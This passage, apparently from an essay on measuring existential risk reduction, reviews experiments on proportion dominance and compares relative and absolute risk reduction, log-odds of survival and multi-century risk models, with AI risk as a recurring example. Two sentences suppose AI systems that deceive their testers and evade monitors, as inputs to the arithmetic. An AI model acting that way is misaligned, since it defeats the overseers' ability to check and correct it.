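The second study asked 162 students whether to send an aircraft with equipment that could keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day. The equipment would meet a further 45% of the need for clean water in the small camp and a further 2% in the large one. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for the small camp and sent the aircraft 93% of the time, compared with 4.54 and 59% for the large camp. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly concluded that the equipment would save many more people in the small camp. Students also gave slightly higher ratings when other aid had already met most of the need, but this hardly changed how often they sent the aircraft.

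The third study asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. For 65% of them, the number rose with the death toll of the disease. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number whatever the death toll, and their median was 100. The students then ranked three treatments with all the figures in view. One saved 10,000 of 15,000 people, a second 15,000 of 160,000 and a third 20,000 of 290,000. More than 60% ranked them by the number saved, and about 16% by the share saved.

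Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, found a similar pattern with medical insurance. People were less willing to pay for government cover against a disease when it had more incurable patients, even though the number who could be cured was the same. In a second experiment, willingness to pay didn't depend on whether people read the benefit as a percentage or as a number of lives, although they knew that some of the risks were much more common than others. Baron suggests that people tend to confuse proportions with differences, as they do other pairs of quantities.

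These experiments usually varied the share while keeping the number of lives fixed. In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) instead had people choose between a larger share and a larger number. In one scenario, attackers have released anthrax over two cities, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. It can save 225 of the 300 people at risk in the first city or 230 of the 920 at risk in the second. Across five such choices, 44 students favoured the larger share in 48% of their answers, even though this saved fewer lives or less of some other resource. In a second study, Bartels asked 70 students after their choices whether the absolute or the relative saving should matter more, and 49 rated the absolute saving higher. Many people who are drawn to the larger share therefore don't endorse it as a principle.

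Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, found that people who would rather save 10 of 10 lives than 11 of 100 did worse on tests of numeracy and deliberate reasoning. Mata found no such link when saving the larger share did not mean saving fewer lives, so preferring high proportions isn't in itself a sign of careless thinking.

Bartels also describes an earlier experiment by Jenni and Loewenstein in which only the denominator changed. People were more willing to support a measure that would prevent two traffic deaths a year at an intersection in Pittsburgh when they read that four people died there annually than when they read that 112 died in the surrounding region. A funder could make the same mistake if told that Project A removes half of the risk from deceptive AI, but not that this is a fifteenth of all existential risk.

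The effect is less dependable than the early studies suggested. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the two refugee studies in five samples, with 4,799 participants recruited online in the United States and Britain. The aircraft study replicated both times. The domestic projects study was repeated three times, and each time people preferred to help the larger camp, the reverse of the original result. One of these reversals was stronger than the original effect (an effect size of 0.21 against 0.14). *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) still describes the loss of value as a general feature of how people think about lives at risk, but the reversals suggest that it depends heavily on how the choice is set up.

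Most of these participants were students or online volunteers making hypothetical choices, and professional grantmakers may do better. The results still support the medical practice of giving both figures. When Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues put the numbers side by side, most students ranked the treatments by lives saved. Bartels's students also had both figures, but they chose the larger share in nearly half of their answers.

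### Equal shares and equal effort

Even so, f may be a good guide to how hard a risk is to reduce. Suppose that each new safeguard stops half of the catastrophes that would have got past the earlier ones. The first safeguard cuts a risk from 40% to 20%, the second to 10% and the third to 5%. If each safeguard takes the same effort, so does each halving, although the absolute reductions are 20, 10 and 5 percentage points. In general, if each unit of effort removes a share k of the remaining risk, x units reduce a risk r to r(1 − k)ˣ. Jones similarly measured the effectiveness of spending in his model by the percentage fall in risk.

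On this view, very large increases in effort can produce a large f. In the discussion under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, one participant imagined a world that had paused a $10 trillion AI industry for years over safety concerns, and guessed that high effort there would be about a thousand times greater than low effort. If every tenfold increase in effort halved the risk, a thousandfold increase would leave an eighth of it.

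The assumption of equal effort suits safeguards that fail independently. It is less plausible if an AI system that can deceive its testers can also evade the people who monitor it, because a second safeguard then stops far fewer than half of the failures that got past the first. It also doesn't suit a risk that depends on one unsolved scientific problem, where years of work might achieve almost nothing until a solution removes most of the danger. The assumption also looks doubtful when catastrophe is nearly certain. Halving a 98% risk means raising the chance of safety from 2% to 51% when almost every known approach fails, and there is no reason to expect that to take the same effort as halving a 2% risk.

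Even if the assumption held exactly, it would establish only the cost of a reduction, not its value. A funder who can halve either a 40% risk or a 10% risk for the same price should start with the larger one, because halving it removes 20 percentage points of risk rather than 5. For a single catastrophe, the value of removing a given share of the risk is always proportional to r. In one model where danger recurs every century, however, the value of removing a given share of this century's risk does not depend on r.

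Calculating f provides a check on absolute claims that sound modest. Thorstad warns that an absolute figure can make a reduction sound easier than it is. Someone who promises to cut a 1% risk by half a percentage point is claiming to halve it, and should have evidence strong enough to support that claim.

### Agreement on f without agreement on r

Estimates of AI risk vary widely, so a measure that doesn't depend on them would be valuable. Suppose one researcher puts AI risk at 5% and another at 50%, but they agree that one testing method would prevent a tenth of AI catastrophes and a second method would prevent a twentieth. They can then agree that the first method is twice as effective. If both methods cost the same and act on the same risk, the researchers can choose between them without agreeing on the size of the risk, r.

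In the four-safeguard model of Cappelen and colleagues, the risk is the product of four probabilities of failure. Suppose a project cuts the failure rate of human oversight by a tenth, whatever that rate is. Then people who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree that f, the share of it removed, is 0.1, because the other three probabilities cancel out.

But suppose the evidence shows that the project makes oversight 5 percentage points more likely to work. An optimist who gives every safeguard a 90% chance of working thinks oversight's failure rate falls from 10% to 5%, which halves the total risk. A pessimist who gives every safeguard a 10% chance thinks it falls from 90% to 85%, which removes only about 6% of the total risk. The pessimist still sees a far larger absolute reduction, 3.6 percentage points compared with 0.005, because the pessimist starts from a total risk of 66%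 and the optimist from 0.01%. They therefore disagree about both f and δ, even though they agree about the project's effect on oversight.

Christiano, for example, allows in his post that a more pessimistic person might put the risk above 10% even if every developer had a very good policy in place. A tenfold cut would leave a risk of at most 10%, even if catastrophe had otherwise been certain. Such a person must therefore expect the policies to cut the risk less than tenfold, as well as disagreeing about the starting risk. Many reasons for pessimism about AI, such as a belief that companies will miss the warning signs, are also reasons to doubt that a particular remedy will work.

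When people agree on f, they can divide the work. Engineers can estimate the share of failures that a method would catch, and forecasters can estimate the risk, r. But people still have to multiply the two estimates to compare the method with work on another risk or decide how much to pay for it, so the dispute about r still affects those decisions.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Members of the effective altruism movement often compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt turned this framework into a formula by writing the good that an extra dollar does as a product of three ratios:

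good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar).

The first ratio is scale, or how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. The second is tractability, or how large a share of the problem a 1% increase in resources would solve. The third is neglectedness, or how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents, which is high when few people work on the problem. The share solved and the percentage increase each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel when the three ratios are multiplied, leaving the good done per dollar.

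When the problem is a risk of catastrophe, the share of the problem solved is f. The framework therefore measures progress in relative terms, but it also accounts for the size of the risk, r, through its first ratio, scale. Eliminating a 10% risk removes 10 percentage points and eliminating a 5% risk removes 5, so scale is proportional to r.

Suppose that the world spends $200 million a year on the 10% risk from AI and $100 million on the 5% risk from all other causes. Suppose too that in both fields a 1% increase in resources removes 0.05% of the risk. A funder has $2 million to give:

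| | AI risk | Other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 10% | 5% |
| Increase in resources from $2 million | 1% | 2% |
| Relative reduction (f) | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Absolute reduction (δ) | 0.5 basis points | 0.5 basis points |

The other causes are twice as neglected, so a gift to them removes twice as large a share of their risk. AI risk is twice as large, so the two gifts remove the same number of basis points. A funder who compared only f would wrongly conclude that the gift to the other causes does more.

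The formula also gives the same result wherever the funder draws the boundary of the problem. If the funder counts only deceptive AI, each dollar solves a larger share of the problem, but the scale falls in the same proportion. Errors arise when people use one ratio without the others, or confuse absolute with relative reduction. In the example, the scale of AI risk is 0.038, because eliminating it entirely would add that fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Project A solves a tenth of the problem and so adds 0.0038. A funder who entered its absolute reduction of 1 percentage point as the share solved would get 0.00038, because that counts the starting risk of 10% twice.

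## Other risks in the same period, and measures based on survival

A project that prevents an AI catastrophe secures the future only if nothing else destroys it. When the risks in a period are independent, humanity's chance of avoiding them all is the product of its chances of avoiding each one:

S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

A project that removes δ from the first risk changes only the first factor, so S rises by

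δ × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

The increase in S equals the absolute reduction multiplied by the chance of surviving the other risks, so Project A's one-point cut adds 0.95 points to S and Project B's adds 0.90.

### The 0.01% Fund and the proportional rise in survival

The adjustment is small when the other risks are 5% or 10%, but very large when they are close to 100%. A participant made this point in a discussion of a proposed "0.01% Fund", which would back projects able to lower existential risk by a basis point. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pandemic destroys humanity in 2030, and a project can remove that risk completely. With no other risks, the project lowers total risk from 1% to zero, a gain of 100 basis points. If there is also an independent 99% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2040, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99% without the project and 1% with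 it. The project then lowers total risk from 99.01% to 99%, a gain of one basis point, because AI would still destroy humanity in 99% of the cases where the project prevents a pandemic.

A project a tenth as effective would gain 10 basis points in the first case and a tenth of a basis point in the second. Whether it met the fund's threshold would depend on AI, which the project does nothing about. The participant therefore proposed scoring projects by the proportional rise in the chance of survival:

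(S′ − S) / S = δ / (1 − r),

where S′ is the chance of survival with the project, and r is the risk that the project acts on. The chances of surviving the other risks appear in both S and S′, so they cancel. The pandemic project scores 0.01 / 0.99, or about 1%, whether the other risks are zero or 99%. The person who proposed the fund thought the argument reasonable but had not settled on an answer, and had chosen absolute basis points partly because they were simple and easy to compare with the figures of large grantmakers.

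People who disagree about other dangers can still agree on a project's proportional score. For example, a researcher who puts AI risk at 5% and one who puts it at 80% would give a pandemic project the same score. The score also ranks projects correctly for any one funder, because the starting S is the same for every project. Project A scores 1% / 0.90 = 1.11% and Project B scores 1% / 0.95 = 1.05%, so A ranks above B, as it does by gain in future value. Relative risk reduction reverses this order because it divides δ by the chance of catastrophe instead of the chance of escaping it.

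But the proportional score omits how much value is at stake. If reducing total risk by one basis point is worth $100 million, removing the pandemic risk is worth $10 billion when humanity faces no other danger and $100 million when AI risk is 99%, yet the score is about 1% in both cases. A funder choosing between this project and malaria nets needs the dollar figure, and must estimate AI risk to calculate it. The two researchers would also still disagree about AI projects, because a one-percentage-point cut in AI risk raises the chance of survival by 1.05% for the researcher who starts from a risk of 5%, and by 5% for the one who starts from 80%.

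### Putting money where survival is least likely

Dividing by the chance of survival can, surprisingly, favor the smaller of two percentage-point improvements. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, imagine two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25, to 3.6%, while the larger improvement only doubles it, to 3.2%.

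They derive a rule for dividing a budget when each extra dollar spent on a risk adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of surviving it. For each risk, the funder divides the current chance of survival by the number of points that spending the whole budget on that risk would add. The funder should spend first on the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, the funder should divide further money so that the two stay equal. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another, and a $100 million budget could add 40 points to either. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, and the best split is $75 million for the first risk and $25 million for the second. Both chances then reach 50%, so humanity has a 25% chance of surviving both. An even split would give 40% × 60% = 24%.

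In Elga and colleagues' first experiment, 783 Americans each divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters in several such problems. Participants correctly gave more money to the risks that spending would reduce more, but they divided the budget too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. A second experiment described the same problems in terms of survival, and one group was also told how many times higher the full budget would make the chance of surviving each disaster. Neither change improved the allocations, although 59% of the group given multipliers failed an attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, so that they don't have to combine the projects by intuition.

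The problems in these experiments were often far bleaker than most estimates of the real risks. In one, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving all three. When a reader objected that real risks are much smaller, Elga agreed that the effect is then modest. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small cut in the larger risk adds 10% more to the chance of surviving both than a cut of the same number of percentage points in the smaller one. If the chances are 80% and 99%, it adds about 24% more.

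A funder who accepts the survey medians for AI risk can therefore add up percentage points of risk reduction across causes with little error. A pessimist who puts AI risk at 90% and pandemic risk at 10% can't, because they would have to remove nine times as many points of pandemic risk as of AI risk to do equal good.

### Correlated risks

The agreement about the pandemic project depends on the two risks being independent. One reader of the original example thought total risk should fall from 100% to 99%. That would be correct if the two catastrophes could never both happen, because their probabilities would then add up to 100%. The project would then cut total risk by the full 100 basis points and raise the chance of survival from zero to 1%, an infinite proportional increase. If pandemics struck only in worlds that AI would later destroy anyway, the project would have no effect on either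 measure.

Many dangers share causes. A war between great powers could encourage reckless AI development and also the release of an engineered virus, while competent governments might reduce both risks. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to be somewhat positively correlated. He suggests that people check their priorities by assuming that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anticorrelated. For the 10% AI risk and the 5% risk from other causes, the check gives these results:

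| How the risks are related | Total risk | Fall in total risk if AI risk is eliminated | Fall in total risk if the other risk is eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two catastrophes never coincide | 15% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Independent | 14.5% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points |
| The other catastrophe happens only where an AI catastrophe would too | 10% | 5 points | 0 points |

Eliminating AI risk does more good in every row, so a funder who could eliminate either risk at the same price wouldn't need to know how the two are correlated. The value of work on the smaller risk depends more on the correlation, and could be anything from zero to five points.

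In an appendix to the book, Ord also discusses the odd effects of combining large risks. One effect is that eliminating each risk makes it more valuable to eliminate the next. With three independent risks of 60%, humanity has a 6.4% chance of survival. Eliminating one risk raises this to 16%, eliminating a second raises it to 40%, and eliminating the third makes survival certain. The gains are 9.6, 24 and 60 percentage points.

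When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, Ord recommends dividing the world's resources among them in proportion to each risk's contribution to total risk. This follows, at least approximately, if a 1% increase in the resources for a risk removes the same share of it, whichever risk it is. In the earlier example, spending was already divided this way, so the $2 million gift did equal good in either field.

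In *A Critique of The Precipice*, four participants in a programme for criticising influential texts call Ord's mathematics of combined risks very solid, but object that he doesn't justify the proportional rule and makes little attempt to estimate how tractable each risk is. They think tractability probably differs a great deal between risks, since scientists understand pandemics fairly well but have no comparably precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

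### If safe AI would reduce other risks

AI is unusual among risks because a safe and very capable system might help prevent others, such as pandemics or wars. The value of preventing an AI catastrophe therefore depends on how a project prevents it.

Suppose that other causes carry a 50% risk this century if nobody builds advanced AI, but safe AI would cut that to 10%. A project that reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe this century by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to S if it works by making AI safe, because humanity then survives the other dangers 90% of the time. It adds only 0.5 points if it works by stopping advanced AI from being built. If AI risk is 10%, a complete and permanent ban would lower humanity's chance of survival from 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% to 50%.

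The result reverses if the other risks are small. If they total 5% and safe AI would cut them to 1%, humanity has an 89% chance of survival if it builds AI and a 95% chance if it bans AI. People who agree that AI risk is 10% can therefore disagree about whether to stop AI if they differ on how large the other risks are and how much AI would reduce them. AI also can't help with a disaster that strikes before anyone has built AI, so defences against early pandemics keep more of their value than defences against later ones.

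### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

Economists have studied a related problem for catastrophes that reduce consumption but don't kill everyone. Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that governments cannot judge such catastrophes one at a time, even when the events are independent.

In their simplest example, consumption is 1 today, and two catastrophes are certain to strike later unless society averts them. Each one halves future consumption, so both together would cut it to a quarter. Society's welfare is

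−(1 / consumption today + 1 / consumption later).

With no action, welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Averting one catastrophe at no cost would raise it to −(1 + 2) = −3. Giving up a share w of consumption in both periods divides welfare by 1 − w, so society would pay up to the share at which −3 / (1 − w) = −5, which is 40%. The same method gives 60% for averting both catastrophes, which is less than twice 40%. If there were only one catastrophe, society would pay up to 33% to avert it.

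A second danger therefore raises the value of averting a catastrophe from 33% to 40% of consumption, because it could leave people poorer and make their remaining consumption more valuable to them. A second extinction risk lowers the value of averting the first, because nobody would be left to benefit if the second killed everybody. Averting two extinction risks can also be worth more than the sum of averting each alone. If humanity faces two independent risks of 50%, eliminating either raises its chance of survival from 25% to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points, while eliminating both raises it to 100%, a gain of 75 points. Martin and Pindyck's result also requires that losing a given percentage of consumption hurts a poor society more than a rich one, an assumption they consider standard in economics.

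Costs can also make it best for society to avert only one of two identical catastrophes and accept the other. Suppose averting either one costs 35% of consumption, less than the 40% it is worth. Averting one raises welfare from −5 to −4.62, but averting both raises it only to −4.73, because people who have already given up 35% of their consumption find the next sacrifice much more painful.

Choosing the best project first and then adding others can also fail to produce the best policy. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting the first of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while averting either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A society that could avert only one should choose the first, but the best policy overall is to avert only the other two.

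These complications hardly matter for a charity that spends a few million dollars, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for projects that are few and small compared with the economy. They do matter for budgets as large as the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline for reducing AI risk. A government that spent that much would have less left to spend on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, so it would need to choose all its large programmes together.

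### Log-odds of survival

Almost any project can look futile when its benefit is measured in percentage points by someone who thinks humanity almost certainly won't survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, held that view when he wrote a widely discussed post in 2022. He thought that doubling humanity's chance of survival would still leave it at about zero, and suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity". The suggestion was partly a joke, but he gave dignity a precise measure, the log-odds of survival.

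The odds of survival are S / (1 − S), so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 99% chance is odds of 99. The log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio. In base 2, every doubling of the odds adds one unit, or one bit. The effect of a doubling on S depends heavily on the starting point:

| Survival before | Survival after the odds double | Gain in S | Proportional rise in S | Relative reduction in total risk |
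|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 33% | 33% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5% | 50% |

Adding one bit to the log-odds of survival nearly doubles the chance of survival when survival is very unlikely, and nearly halves the remaining risk when survival is nearly certain. Log-odds therefore behave like the proportional rise in survival in the first case and like relative risk reduction in the second.

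One objection to measuring survival in log-odds is that equal steps do not have equal value. Doubling the odds of survival from a starting probability of 50% raises that probability by about 167 times as much as doubling them from 0.1%. A project that raised the probability of survival from 99% to 100% would score infinitely many bits, though it would add only one percentage point.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that someone who maximises average log-odds may choose a lower chance of survival. Suppose the options are a fixed 0.5% chance of survival and a coin toss that leads to either a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The coin toss is better, because it gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log-odds are about the same as those of a fixed 0.32% chance, so this person would turn it down. They might also avoid finding out how dangerous AI is, because learning the answer would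 move their estimate up or down, which would lower their log-odds on average.

Defenders reply that log-odds measure how much a project contributes, just as dollars measure wealth without measuring how much good it does its owner. Suppose ten projects each double the odds of survival, starting from a 0.1% chance. Together they raise the chance to about 51%, and each adds one bit of log-odds. In percentage points, the first adds 0.1 and the tenth about 17, but all ten were needed to reach 51%, and whichever project came last would have added the 17 points.

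Yudkowsky compared the approach to a gambler who stakes only a fraction of their money on each bet. He thought it sensible to pursue gains in log-odds in the short term if more such gains will be available later and nobody expects a single project to add much probability. He wrote that the long-run aim is still absolute probability. His critic answered that anyone who expects a series of such gains should already put the chance of survival much higher. For example, a person who is confident that ten doublings are coming can't also believe that humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival.

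### Choosing AI safety work when the baseline is uncertain

Most people are unsure how likely humanity is to survive AI, and this affects which projects they should support. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to a hard world, where the chance of survival is 1%, and an easier world, where it is 50%. A project would double the odds of survival in either world. The chance of survival would rise by 0.98 percentage points in the hard world, to 1.98%, and by 16.7 points in the easier world, to 66.7%. The average gain is 8.8 points, and about 94% of it comes from the easier world. A funder who started from the average chance of survival, 25.5%, would overestimate the gain as 15.1 points.

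The easier world contributes half of the expected gain even if the funder thinks it is only 5.6% likely. So a funder who is moderately uncertain about which world we are in should favour work that helps where survival is neither very likely nor very unlikely. For example, one project might double the odds of survival but work only in the hard world, while another raises the odds by a tenth but works only in the easier world. If the two worlds are equally likely, the first project adds an average of 0.5 percentage points to the probability of survival and the second adds 1.2. Scored in log-odds, the first would look about seven times better. Very safe worlds also contribute little, since doubling the odds when survival is already 99% likely adds only half a percentage point.

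These figures assume that the project has the same effect on the odds wherever it works, which is often doubtful. A monitoring method that catches clumsy deception might help a great deal if AI systems turn out to be clumsy deceivers, but do nothing if they are skilled. The funder therefore has to estimate how much each method would improve the chance of survival in each world, then multiply that gain by the credence in that world.

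Yudkowsky's behaviour partly fits this calculation. He wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought survival was around 50% likely, because effort then made the most difference. But he warned against planning only for worlds where a favourite plan could succeed. People who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption, and five independent assumptions that are each 50% likely have only a 3% chance of all being true. Someone who gives the easier world a credence of 0.1% should expect more than 98% of the gain from doubling the odds to come from the hard world, and should choose projects that could work there.

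## Risk in later centuries: when each measure tracks value

Humanity could avoid every catastrophe this century and still destroy itself in the next, so the value of preventing a catastrophe now depends on how long humanity would last afterwards. The examples so far have included this in a single number, F. Whether absolute or relative risk reduction has a constant value depends on how dangerous those later centuries will be.

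### Period risk and cumulative risk

Period risk is the risk of catastrophe within one stretch of time, usually a century. Cumulative risk is the risk of at least one catastrophe over many periods together. If the risk is r in each of N centuries, independently, the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

A risk of 1% per century adds up to 63% over 100 centuries and to 99.996% over 1,000.

A well-known claim that Nick Bostrom made in 2013 depends on this distinction. He imagined Earth supporting a billion people for another billion years, which gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth at least 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives. He called the scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

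The multiplication assumes that a rescued future lasts the full billion years, or ten million centuries. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the working paper behind his later article, Thorstad (2023) considers how low the risk would have to be for humanity to survive that long. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance requires a constant risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century. (The working paper prints 1.6, but the equation gives 1.8.) Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's figure at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Thorstad concludes that a tiny reduction in cumulative risk can require an enormous reduction in period risk, most of it in centuries that people alive today can't control.

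Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and a project lowers it by 10⁻⁸ in this century only. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries, counting this one, which is 5 billion lives on Bostrom's figures. The project then saves an expected 50 lives instead of 100 million.

Toby Ord replied in the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the project doesn't have to cause the low later risk. Bostrom only needs some chance that risk will fall that far for other reasons. Ord pointed out that the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so risks near one in a billion per year do occur in nature. He thought a one-in-a-million chance of such safety would be enough for Bostrom's argument, and his own estimate was much higher. On the Earthbound figures alone, however, a 10% chance would reduce the 100 million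 lives saved to 10 million, and a one-in-a-million chance would reduce them to about 100. The argument therefore requires either a chance far higher than one in a million or a far larger future.

Risk could also be concentrated in an early bottleneck. A commenter on Eevee and Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (2023), a blog version of the argument, supposed that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Raising the overall chance of lasting a billion years by 10⁻⁸ would then require raising the chance of surviving the first thousand by 0.01 percentage points, from 1% to 1.01%. A large programme might conceivably achieve that without doing anything about the distant future. Thorstad answered that anyone who expects risk to fall steeply must explain why, since technology drives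 the risk and keeps advancing.

### The same risk in every century

Ord and Thomas Adamczewski built a simple model of recurring risk, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, named the Simple Model and extended. It has three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk, r. And every catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no further value. The expected value of the future is then

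v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 2%, it is worth 49v.

A project that acts only on this century's risk makes it more likely that humanity gets through the century. If humanity does, it gains the value of this century and then faces the same prospects again, which together are worth

v + v(1 − r) / r = v / r.

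An absolute reduction of δ is therefore worth δv/r. A one-point cut is worth 0.05v when r is 20% and 0.5v when r is 2%, because humanity, if saved, lasts ten times as long on average at the lower risk. A relative reduction of f lowers the risk by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r = fv. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, because halving it from 20% removes ten times as much risk but saves a future one-tenth as long.

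In the Simple Model, a given relative reduction is worth the same whatever the level of risk, while a given absolute reduction is worth less the higher the risk. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only v. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses this limit to argue against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than other causes. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

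### Growing value and permanent reductions

Future centuries may be worth more than this one if populations grow or people live better. *High risk, low reward* also gives the value of a 10% relative reduction this century under several patterns of growth:

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
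| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 75 million v |

Under linear growth, the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, and under quadratic growth a hundred times as much. Cubic growth might occur if humanity spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. When value grows over time, the worth of both relative and absolute reductions depends on the existing risk. With linear growth, a relative reduction is worth fv/r and an absolute one δv/r², so a one-percentage-point cut is worth a hundred times as much at 2% risk as at 20%. The difference is this large because most of the value lies in distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if risk is high.

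If value grows exponentially and fast enough, the total becomes infinite. With a 20% risk per century, growth of 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year, would be enough. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. He calculates that at 2.1% growth a year, income per head would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

Value could also shrink if the population falls. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ would then save at most 300 lives. Nobody can forecast birth rates over thousands of years with much confidence, but the projection shows that humanity could survive for a long time with a small population.

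A project might also lower risk in later centuries. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth Nv in the Simple Model. Cutting the risk by a share f in every century, for ever, is worth

f / (1 − f) × v / r.

At 20% risk per century, a permanent 10% relative reduction is worth about 0.56v, and even a permanent 90% reduction is worth only 45v. The value grows without limit as the relative reduction, f, approaches 1, but nobody has proposed a project that could permanently remove all risk. The value of a permanent absolute reduction depends even more heavily on the initial risk. Reducing the risk in every century by one percentage point is worth about 0.26v if the risk was 20% and 50v if it was 2%.

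### One dangerous century

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that many civilisations might gain the ability to destroy themselves before they learned restraint.

Suppose the risk is r this century and falls to 0.1% in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it gains v now and a future worth v × 0.999 / 0.001 = 999v, for a total of 1,000v. An absolute reduction of δ is therefore worth 1,000vδ, whatever r is, while a relative reduction of f is worth 1,000vfr, which rises with r.

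| Risk after this century | Project | Value if r = 20% | Value if r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 1-point cut | 0.05v | 0.5v |
| The same as now | 10% relative cut | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% per century | 1-point cut | 10v | 10v |
| 0.1% per century | 10% relative cut | 20v | 2v |

In both models, the value of a project that acts only on this century's risk is the absolute reduction δ multiplied by the value of surviving the century. If the later future is equally good however dangerous the present is, a given absolute reduction always has the same value. If later risk stays equal to present risk r, a higher r shortens the expected future in proportion, so a given relative reduction always has the same value. Pessimism about this century therefore makes a one-point cut in risk less valuable if the danger lasts forever. If the danger ends soon, a higher r doesn't change the value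 of a one-point cut, but it makes each percentage of relative reduction more valuable.

A funder comparing projects that all act on this century's risk can ignore this dispute. Project A stays slightly ahead of Project B in either model, because the value of surviving the century multiplies both gains equally. Later risk matters when the funder compares A with malaria nets, or with a project whose protection lasts longer.

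The hypothesis only supports very large values if the danger passes quickly. Thorstad works out the value of a 10% relative reduction this century when risk stays at 20% for several centuries before it falls. The column for one century follows from the same formula:

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
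| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

If the period of danger is longer, a given absolute reduction is also no longer worth exactly the same at every level of risk. With five dangerous centuries and 0.1% risk per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 4.1v if each dangerous century has a 20% risk, and 9.3v if each has a 2% risk. This difference is much smaller than the tenfold one in the Simple Model.

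### How long a reduction lasts

Both models use a century as their shortest unit of time, although a law that restricts AI might last only until the next election. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán uses years instead. He defines a project's persistence as how long it lowers risk, and considers cases from 1 to 2,000 years.

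In one of his examples, the annual risk is 0.2229% for 100 years, which adds up to about 20%, and then falls to 0.01%. The universe ends after 10,000 years, and each year of survival has the same value. If a project halves the risk from the start, its value depends on persistence as follows:

| Years for which the project halves the risk | Gain, in years of present value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 29 |
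| 50 | 292 |
| 100 | 599 |
| 500 | 709 |
| 2,000 | 1,078 |

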